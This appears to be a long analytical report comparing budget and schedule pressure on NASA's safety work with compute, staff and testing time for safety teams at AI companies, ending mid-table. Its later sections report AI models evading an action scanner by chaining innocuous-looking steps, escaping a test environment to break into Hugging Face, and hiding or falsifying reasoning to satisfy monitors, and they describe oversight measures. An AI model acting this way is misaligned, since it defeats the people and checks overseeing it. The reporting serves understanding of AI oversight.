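Starliner's return is also the best evidence that NASA had improved since Columbia. NASA's managers did not know exactly what was wrong with the thrusters, and they treated this uncertainty as a reason not to put the crew back on board. Managers had treated uncertainty about Columbia's wing in the opposite way. The 2024 decision was easier, though, because the crew were safe on the station and another spacecraft could collect them.

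### The cuts of 2025 and the Voyager Declaration

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by almost 25 percent, according to Science Friday's *NASA Employees Protest Cuts In Formal Dissent Letter* (2025). By July at least 3,000 employees were taking offers to resign. At a staff meeting on 25 June, NASA's leaders said they wanted to make the technical authority more efficient. Vanessa Wyche, the acting associate administrator, said one question was "how much should we be spending on oversight?"

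On 21 July, 287 scientists and current and former employees protested in an open letter, Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*. They wrote that NASA should change the technical authority only to improve safety, "not in anticipation of future budget cuts", and that a "culture of organizational silence" had already turned the agency away from the lessons of Columbia. They submitted the letter as a Formal Dissent, NASA's procedure for taking a serious disagreement to higher management. The number of signatories later reached 363.

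More than half of the original signatories, 156 people, withheld their names, for fear of retaliation according to the letter. They had a formal right to dissent but did not trust NASA enough to use it openly. The Environmental Protection Agency had put about 140 people on leave that month after employees there signed a similar letter, according to CNN's *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025).

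This comes closer to direct evidence that cuts and silence go together than anything from the 1990s, because the people involved said so at the time. But the signatories were self-selected, and they objected to many things besides safety, including canceled science missions and the end of diversity programs. They described no specific technical danger that anyone had kept quiet about. They also blamed the silence on fear of punishment, whereas the Board's theory was that people learned from cuts which goals mattered.

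One signatory, former astronaut Garrett Reisman, thought some changes to the technical authority might be welcome because NASA may have become too cautious after Columbia. He signed because he did not trust the administration to make them carefully. NASA's press secretary replied that the agency would never compromise on safety and would design any staff reductions to protect safety-critical roles.

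The Goddard center in Maryland lost 40 percent of its workforce in 2025 alone. The shuttle workforce had taken nine years to shrink by about as much. NASA was also consolidating Goddard's buildings, and in September 2026 *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026) reported that employees said they had lost vital equipment and staff because of abrupt moves. Congress had ordered a study of Goddard from the National Academies. *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reported the study's conclusion that the losses and rapid consolidation had compromised the center's ability to carry out future missions safely and successfully. Goddard mostly builds science spacecraft that carry no crew, so a missed problem there would most likely lead to the loss of a telescope or satellite.

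### A date for the Moon

NASA is working toward another fixed date. Isaacman wants to land astronauts on the Moon before China does and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. The landing mission, Artemis IV, is due in 2028. In October 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said it would formally recommend that NASA re-examine the plan, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

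The landers are new designs that have to refuel in space, which nobody has done with the very cold propellants they use. The panel had heard that one lander would need 22 launches' worth of propellant, though SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the number at six to eight. Before astronauts land, NASA requires only one landing without a crew, followed by an engine restart. It does not require a test of the lander's takeoff and return to lunar orbit, which the astronauts will depend on to get home.

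The panel also praised many of Isaacman's changes, including his decision to turn Artemis III from a Moon landing into a practice flight in Earth orbit, which gave up an early landing for more testing. The panel has no power to delay Artemis IV, and Isaacman has said he hopes for a second landing in the same year.

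## 2023 to 2026: computing power, staff and testing time for safety at AI companies

AI companies also decide how much money, staff, time and compute their safety teams get. A safety team is the staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of a company's models, and compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Safety experiments often require training a large model or running one many thousands of times, on chips the company could otherwise use to build its next model or serve customers.

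Nobody has investigated an AI company as thoroughly as the Board investigated NASA. Outsiders rely on company statements, on people who speak under their own names (often after resigning), and on press reports that cite anonymous sources. A company's statements are much better evidence of what it promised than of whether it kept the promise. Anonymous sources often know more about whether it did, but readers can't judge their motives or how much they saw.

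### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment, and gave it four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, would lead it. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

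The promise was vaguer than most people thought. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, so it was unclear whether the compute was for Superalignment alone. The promise also covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute roughly triples every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 100 units in July 2023 would become 300 a year later and 2,700 by July 2026. OpenAI could then have kept its promise even as the 20 units it had promised fell from 20 percent of its total to less than 7 percent after one year and less than 1 percent after three.

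*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six anonymous sources familiar with the work of OpenAI's safety team, who said the team never got close to the promised 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The team received much less in the company's quarterly compute budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, or whether OpenAI might provide most of it only in the fourth year.

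Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, relayed the refusals, the sources said, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's requests for comment. The sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about that clause, was embarrassed by it, and would have it removed. He also said OpenAI had never used it.

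Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote on X under his own name that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research was getting harder to do. Goldman (2024) reported that in the same posts Leike urged the remaining employees to change the company's culture.

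Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to concentrate more on testing models in development and less on theories about how to control future ones. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other research groups.

Leike and the six anonymous sources agree that the team was short of computing power, which makes this the best-documented case of an AI company denying resources to safety staff. The reason is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. The sixth said the shortage had existed from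 the start. If the five are right, an internal power struggle may have hurt the team as much as product launches did.

OpenAI later changed its description of the promise. In the summer of 2024, after US senators asked whether the company would honor it, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The new version is easier to meet in one respect, because it could include the filters and checks that OpenAI runs on its products every day. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check either version.

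### Less time for testing

Some staff at AI companies were already worried about rushed safety work in early 2024. In March, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government in which workers at leading AI companies raised significant concerns. The report didn't identify the workers, so readers can't tell how typical they were.

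The first detailed account of a rushed test concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous people, that safety staff had felt pressured to hurry through a new set of tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognized that the launch had been stressful. An anonymous member of the team responsible for the tests said one week had been enough to finish them but acknowledged that the schedule had been squeezed.

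In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with several months in the past, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model that was about to launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Another complaint was that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

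OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This reply is partly fair, because a computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks. But automated tests look for dangers that someone has already thought of, and the tester's point about GPT-4 was that people needed time to find the others.

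Some companies also released models before they published their safety findings. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report later, explaining that the first release was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its safety report the following month. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the decision to launch without a report "reckless". He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices, but at least did some safety testing before launch and documented it. A company that publishes its report late may still have tested the model before release, but outsiders can't object until the model is already in use.

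The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the leading companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The index relies mainly on public documents and on companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company that writes thorough policies can score well without giving its safety staff more time.

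### Safety teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI has closed or broken up at least three teams working on the long-term risks of AI. Two of them dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

| Date | Team | Its job | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | OpenAI moved about 25 people to other research groups after both leaders left |
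| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI closed it when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Making sure AGI benefits everyone | OpenAI reassigned its members and made its head, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist |

Journalist Casey Newton revealed the last closure, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) relayed his report. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganization.

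Closing a team doesn't always reduce the amount of safety work. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes partly defended the decision to move the Superalignment researchers into the main research organization, but agreed that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work beside the people building a model may see problems earlier and get access to the model more easily. But their managers are then likely to be responsible for finishing a model, and nobody outside the company can see how many hours still go to safety.

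Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI's safety work by August 2024, including John Schulman, a cofounder. Another of the eight, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit in April because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He told the magazine that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He based this on his own knowledge of the staff, and OpenAI has not published a figure.

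The people who left had different reasons. Schulman went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He said publicly that he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI, and that its leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. Leike also went to Anthropic. In such cases the industry kept the researcher, but OpenAI lost someone who knew its models and could argue with its managers.

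*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that four more senior people had recently left OpenAI: Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests; Achiam; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Axios gave no reasons for their departures. OpenAI had just paused some of its training, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought even more researchers would have left if it hadn't. If he was right, safety researchers have some power beyond their formal positions because rivals want to hire them.

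Collections of such stories can make the evidence look larger than it is. *The OpenAI Files*, a long report that two nonprofit watchdogs published in June 2025, questioned OpenAI's leadership and commitment to safety. According to Fortune (2025), it drew on legal documents, media coverage and insiders' accounts. Much of that material was already public, so the report is a useful reference but adds little independent confirmation.

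### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had made the industry's best-known promise to give safety work enough time. In a 2023 policy, it promised to pause training or delay a release if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them, regardless of what other companies did. A safety team that had fallen behind could in principle have made the company wait until the team caught up.

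In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic kept some obligations, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. It has since said it would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware.

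Kaplan makes a serious argument that if one careful company stops and three less careful ones don't, the world will get the same technology a little later from people who worry about it less. The argument also fits Anthropic's commercial interest very well, and each of its rivals could make it too. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

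Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for the race they now cited as their reason. He argued that they had held off meaningful regulation for years when they could have pressed governments to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. Atlas Daily published his comments in *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which drew on a report by Axios.

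A dispute with the US military soon gave Kaplan's argument some support. Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the Defense Department could use its models, and the department cut its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Anthropic got some reward from the public, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, but its refusal had not kept AI out of the work it objected to.

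### What share goes to safety

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a rare figure for how much compute it gives to safety. The company wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wanted to give the public a view of the pace of development. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development that AI carried out took about 12 percent.

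The figure covers a single week. It is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips used to serve customers, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. It can't sensibly be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the compute the company had secured by one point in 2023.

Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure its total effort, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The caution is reasonable, since a researcher who spends a month working out why a model lied may use few chips. But the Superalignment team said it lacked compute, so a low share could also mean that safety researchers asked for more and did not get it.

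Safety's small share of spending can still be a large amount of money. By Josh You's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If, for illustration, half of that quarter's spending went to research and development, safety's 6 percent would be about $300 million, or more than two-thirds of the 2023 total. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the dangers grow, and most of the rest of the research budget goes to making the models more capable.

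凤凰网 also reported how Anthropic supervises its internal AI agents, which gives some idea of how scarce human attention is. In August its systems examined more than a billion decisions by agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002 percent, or at least 20,000. Another system checks the agents' work afterward. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Human review therefore depends heavily on whether the automated system selects the right 50.

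Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to check such measurements. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had asked for something similar in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage, the lead author, formerly headed OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The paper proposed that auditors see how a company divides its compute, read its records of decisions and interview its staff, because most outside assessments rely on what companies choose to make public.

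Several basic figures are still missing. No leading AI company regularly publishes:

- how it divides all its compute between safety research, other research and customers
- how many people work mainly on safety, and how that number has changed
- how much money it spends on safety
- how many days testers had with the final version of each model
- how often safety teams asked for more compute or time, and how often managers refused

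The last of these would be the best indicator of organizational backing, because a company could give safety work a large share of its compute and still refuse the most important request.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit at least a quarter of their compute to safety before their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd found that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's construction cost. There is no particular reason AI should need the same proportion, and ptd treats the number as a politically realistic start. A fixed share would tempt companies to relabel ordinary work as safety, unless auditors could check how the compute was used.

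*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare two sources of extra compute for safety research. A company can take it from customers, which worsens their service without slowing research on more capable models, or from that research, which delays the next advance. Taking it from customers does less harm when they would value that advance highly, because a delay would then hurt them more than worse service. Under the model's standard assumptions, extra safety research with compute taken from customers, most of it done early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the danger was smaller to begin with. Those numbers depend on how much safety a given amount of research produces, which nobody has measured.

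### Launches that companies held back

Companies have also delayed or restricted models for safety reasons, at some disadvantage to themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone would be able to download. It was the second delay in four weeks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Altman said the company needed more time to review high-risk areas because it could not take the weights back once they were released. The Chinese company Moonshot released a competing model the same week, and OpenAI released its own in August.

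Anthropic went further in April 2026 by not selling Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their own systems first. The Blaze listed Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them.

A warning that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Skeptics of the Mythos decision recalled that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, a model that seems harmless next to later ones. There was better evidence for the warning about Mythos. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

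Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Customers complained about the price, how Anthropic shared their data, and the model refusing too readily. In September the company released versions meant to address those complaints, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones, so a safety team has to defend the safeguards to paying customers as well as to its own managers.

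OpenAI also paused internal use of a new model that could work on its own for long periods. The model had learned to get around a scanner that checked its actions by taking steps that each looked acceptable but together did something nobody would have approved. OpenAI wrote that it paused the model because of incidents like this one and rebuilt its safeguards to check whole sequences of actions.

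### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The largest slowdown followed an accident in July 2026, when some models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy.

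OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Research on other subjects and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

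OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run in which a model could use tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. It now required monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

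OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models, so a job on 1,000 chips needs about 200 more for monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company would not charge customers for this. The number matches the 2023 promise only by coincidence. The Superalignment team had wanted the compute for research on controlling future models, while the compute in 2026 went to monitoring models that OpenAI was already building.

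OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders can't check the total cost, though experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The two-week pause and the suspended run are better evidence of commitment than a promised percentage, because OpenAI gave up something its researchers wanted while its rivals kept working. But it acted only after its models had broken into another company.

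The pause was also short. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. By late October Astra was on the market. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had welcomed the slowdown and argued that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, however long that was. On that view a short pause is fine if OpenAI met the standard, but the company was rewriting its safety policy at the time and decided for itself when it had done enough.

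Anthropic took the opposite position in an August 2026 risk report, concluding that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would misbehave when the stakes were high, from "very low" to "low". Its own models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests because someone had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations after their incidents to add monitoring and other protections.

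The same report described an unreleased "Model 2", which seemed to be stronger than anything Anthropic sold. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains experimental models that it never means to sell, which suggests that it was not holding back a launch for safety. Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for programming and producing data. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models.

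### Warnings from inside

Disagreement within Anthropic soon became public too. On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that senior colleagues softened this view in the press but expressed fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct.

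Samuel Marks, who had criticized xAI the year before, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, Fortune (2026) reported. He believed researchers could nudge AI systems toward better behavior but had no reliable way to align them.

This testimony is unusual because Hubinger had not resigned and led the research in question. Later that month he wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". He was quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called on the industry to slow down together. Anthropic's head of alignment could therefore say in public that safety work was falling behind, and its chief executive partly agreed. Neither claimed that the company had refused a particular request for chips, staff or time. The company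 kept training new models.

Anonymous employees made stronger claims in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. In internal tests, they said, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the systems monitoring them.

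Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Both companies had strong financial reasons to keep releasing models. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time, and OpenAI was preparing to. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares such pressure to the pressure at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

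The article is better evidence of what some employees expect from their leaders than of how those leaders have treated them. Its sources described a fear of what executives might do, but no case in which executives had released a dangerous model over the objections of safety staff. The article gives no figures for the resources safety teams requested or received. Two dozen sources are a lot for a report of this kind, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are more likely to call a reporter.

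OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. It did not say what would trigger a longer delay, and since February it has not been committed to stopping on its own.

The employees' debate was partly about keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which would spare safety teams the pressure of a launch date. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests, before any launch. The companies also already rely on unreleased models for much of their work.

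## How far the NASA case applies to AI companies

Writers who compare AI companies with NASA usually start from the Challenger accident and say little about budgets. In 2023, AI safety researchers cited Challenger as a warning that skilled, well-meaning organizations can still have catastrophes. They pointed out that the space race had largely faded by 1986, and argued that reducing competition between AI companies would therefore not be enough to prevent accidents. They wanted each company to appoint a chief risk officer, have internal auditors report to its board, and have safety researchers make up at least 30 percent of its research scientists.

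In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues instead used Challenger as an example of production pressure. NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times, and engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The two readings are compatible, since an organization can put itself under pressure even without a rival. At AI companies, though, they trace the pressure to competition among the companies and between the United States and China, and their argument does not involve budget cuts.

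They also studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Across the three cases, they found people treating past success as proof of safety, divisions that kept warnings from those in charge, and overseers who had lost their independence. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that cases chosen this way cannot show how often such conditions end in disaster. They also concede that what outsiders can see of AI companies would fit organizations that are learning as well as ones that are drifting.

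Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), draw on Challenger, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, among other failures. They mention pressure to finish work under budget, but put more weight on rushed schedules and bad incentives. They reject discussions of risk "from AI" itself, especially from systems that nobody has built yet, because they think harm comes from the way people, organizations and software interact.

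People who worry about human extinction can still accept most of the organizational lessons that Kroll and colleagues draw. The two groups disagree more sharply about how to spend safety money. Kroll and colleagues think alignment research and benchmarks improve components but do not make a whole system safe. On that view, a company could double the compute for its alignment team and be little safer if nobody could stop a release.

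Challenger is a natural choice for these writers because Vaughan developed her theory from that accident. But Columbia adds a decade of documented cuts, and its timing is closer to that of AI development. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the Challenger engineers argued for one evening before launch, while the Columbia engineers found their problem after launch and had days to discuss it. AI companies also keep learning about a model after they release it.

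### Comparing the mechanisms

At NASA, the programs bought safety work from the offices that were supposed to check them. Accounts of OpenAI's Superalignment team describe a simpler arrangement, in which senior managers responsible for research and technology decided how many chips the team got. In both arrangements, the safety staff depended on people whose other projects needed the same resources. But the evidence about OpenAI concerns one team, and most of it comes from anonymous sources. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that went to safety in a single week, but that figure does not show who decides the share or how much the safety teams had asked for.

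On paper, AI companies look better equipped than NASA was to stop a launch. In September 2024 OpenAI said that a committee of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. NASA's shuttle safety offices had no power as strong as this. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without a veto among the symptoms of bad incentives in AI development, and OpenAI's committee at least partly addresses that criticism.

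A formal power is hard to judge until someone uses it against the wishes of the people in charge. NASA's safety chief and chief engineer both recorded "no-go" for a 2006 launch, and the Administrator went ahead anyway. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff at AI companies to have a power to delay that the managers responsible for shipping cannot override, and they want managers to answer each objection in writing. There is little public evidence about how often anyone at an AI company has tried to block a release and been overruled.

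The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies have reversed the burden of proof as NASA did. Barkett and colleagues write that they have, but three of the four works cited for this claim date from 2018 or earlier, before the current race to release chatbots, so it rests more on theory than on observed decisions. OpenAI put the burden on those who wanted to continue when it paused some training in August 2026 because it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability. Its 30-minute rule for serious alerts does the same. But Anthropic decided that month that it did not need to pause, although its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models.

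NASA and AI companies are most alike in what happens to safety work when a deadline is at risk. Shuttle managers protected the Node 2 launch date by cutting inspections and tests. Testers of OpenAI's models said they had days for testing where they once had months, though OpenAI attributes some of the difference to automation. Kroll and colleagues say that rushed organizations generally make up for delays by taking time from their safety margins. One of their examples is the submarine Scorpion, which sank in 1968 after the Navy left safety-critical work out of its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.

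NASA also kept launching while the deadline for a foam fix slipped. Google and xAI similarly released models before publishing their safety reports. The comparison is loose, since a late report may describe tests that the company finished on time, whereas NASA had not fixed the foam.

Staff at AI companies can see what their employers put first. OpenAI publicly promised compute to Jan Leike's team, and managers turned down the team's requests for it. This evidence is more direct than the evidence from NASA, where the Board mostly inferred how employees interpreted the cuts. The Board also argued that employees who noticed NASA's priorities kept quiet, but there is little evidence of this at AI companies. Leike criticized OpenAI under his own name, and Anthropic's head of alignment similarly criticized Anthropic while still working there. Less senior staff may be quieter, and OpenAI's exit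 agreements once gave them a financial reason to be.

### Where AI companies differ

The most obvious difference is money. The shuttle lost about a third of its purchasing power from 1993 to 2002, while AI companies' spending on compute is multiplying. A company with so much money can afford both more safety work and more products, but money does not ensure that managers heed warnings. NASA had ample funds for its return to flight in 2005 and still rushed. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank, which wanted to keep growing, changed the assumptions in its risk model after an internal test showed that higher interest rates would badly hurt its bonds. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

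The pressure on AI companies also comes from rivals and investors, whereas NASA's came mainly from the White House, Congress and its own leaders. Boeing is a better comparison for this kind of pressure. When Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing chose to modify its old 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. It then added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Barkett and colleagues point out that Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and that FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

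Competition can weaken safety work much as budget cuts can, but the remedy is different. Congress could have relieved the pressure on NASA by giving it more money or dropping a deadline. Nobody can relieve a single AI company this way, because its rivals would carry on. Relief would have to come from regulation or an agreement between companies. Congress also sent auditors into NASA and published what they found, while investors have no comparable duty to tell the public how a company treats its safety staff.

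AI companies can withdraw or patch many releases, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle that was already falling apart. The ability to fix a release later makes some early releases reasonable, since users find faults that testers miss. It does not help with models whose weights anyone can download, or with accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

NASA calculated after the accident that workers could have had Atlantis ready for a rescue launch by 10 February, up to five days before Columbia's supplies ran out. But managers would have had to know how bad the damage was by the seventh day of the flight, and they had turned down requests for pictures of it. An AI company likewise can withdraw a model only once it has noticed the harm and accepted that it is serious.

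Barkett and colleagues argue that if a company releases a model in stages and moves to the next stage unless someone finds a failure, the burden of proof still falls on the people urging caution. They would make each stage depend on positive evidence of safety and let someone outside the release team stop the release.

Safety research can also make products better. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't invent facts, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for some of this work. That reason applies only to dangers that cause the company visible losses. NASA paid to replace damaged tiles but not to test the effect of foam hitting a carbon panel, a danger that had not yet cost it any money. Work on controlling models much stronger than today's may lack a commercial incentive too, because no customer is complaining yet.

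AI has no settled engineering requirements, and of its differences from the NASA case, this is the hardest to answer. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed dangerous debris, so investigators could show that the agency had come to accept a violation. With a language model, it is often unclear whether odd behavior is a fault at all. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it makes drift easier, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. They may be right, but the lack of a fixed requirement also makes it much easier for people to see drift in any change they dislike.

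The companies' own written policies offer a partial substitute. Barkett and colleagues propose a test in which a company's policy changes should follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitors' actions if it is drifting. By that test, OpenAI's monitoring requirement of August 2026 looks like learning, because it followed a break-in by the company's own models. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone looks more like drift, since Jared Kaplan defended it by pointing to competitors. The test can indicate what prompted a change, but not whether the change was wise.

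AI researchers also know far more about organizational failure than NASA's managers did, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their comparison. But that knowledge helps only if it reaches the people making decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the Navy's reactor program had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996, while NASA had not used any of its past accidents, including Challenger, to train new engineers.

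### When safety's share matters

Suppose an AI company has 100 units of compute and gives 10 of them to safety. A year later it has 500 units and gives safety 20, and its newest model takes five times as much compute to run as the previous year's. The safety team's compute has doubled, but its share has fallen from 10 percent to 4 percent. Whether the team can do more than before depends on how much of its work requires running the newest model.

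| If the team spends its compute on | Cost in year one | Cost in year two | What the budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on a small model that stays the same size | 2 units each | 2 units each | 5 experiments, then 10 |
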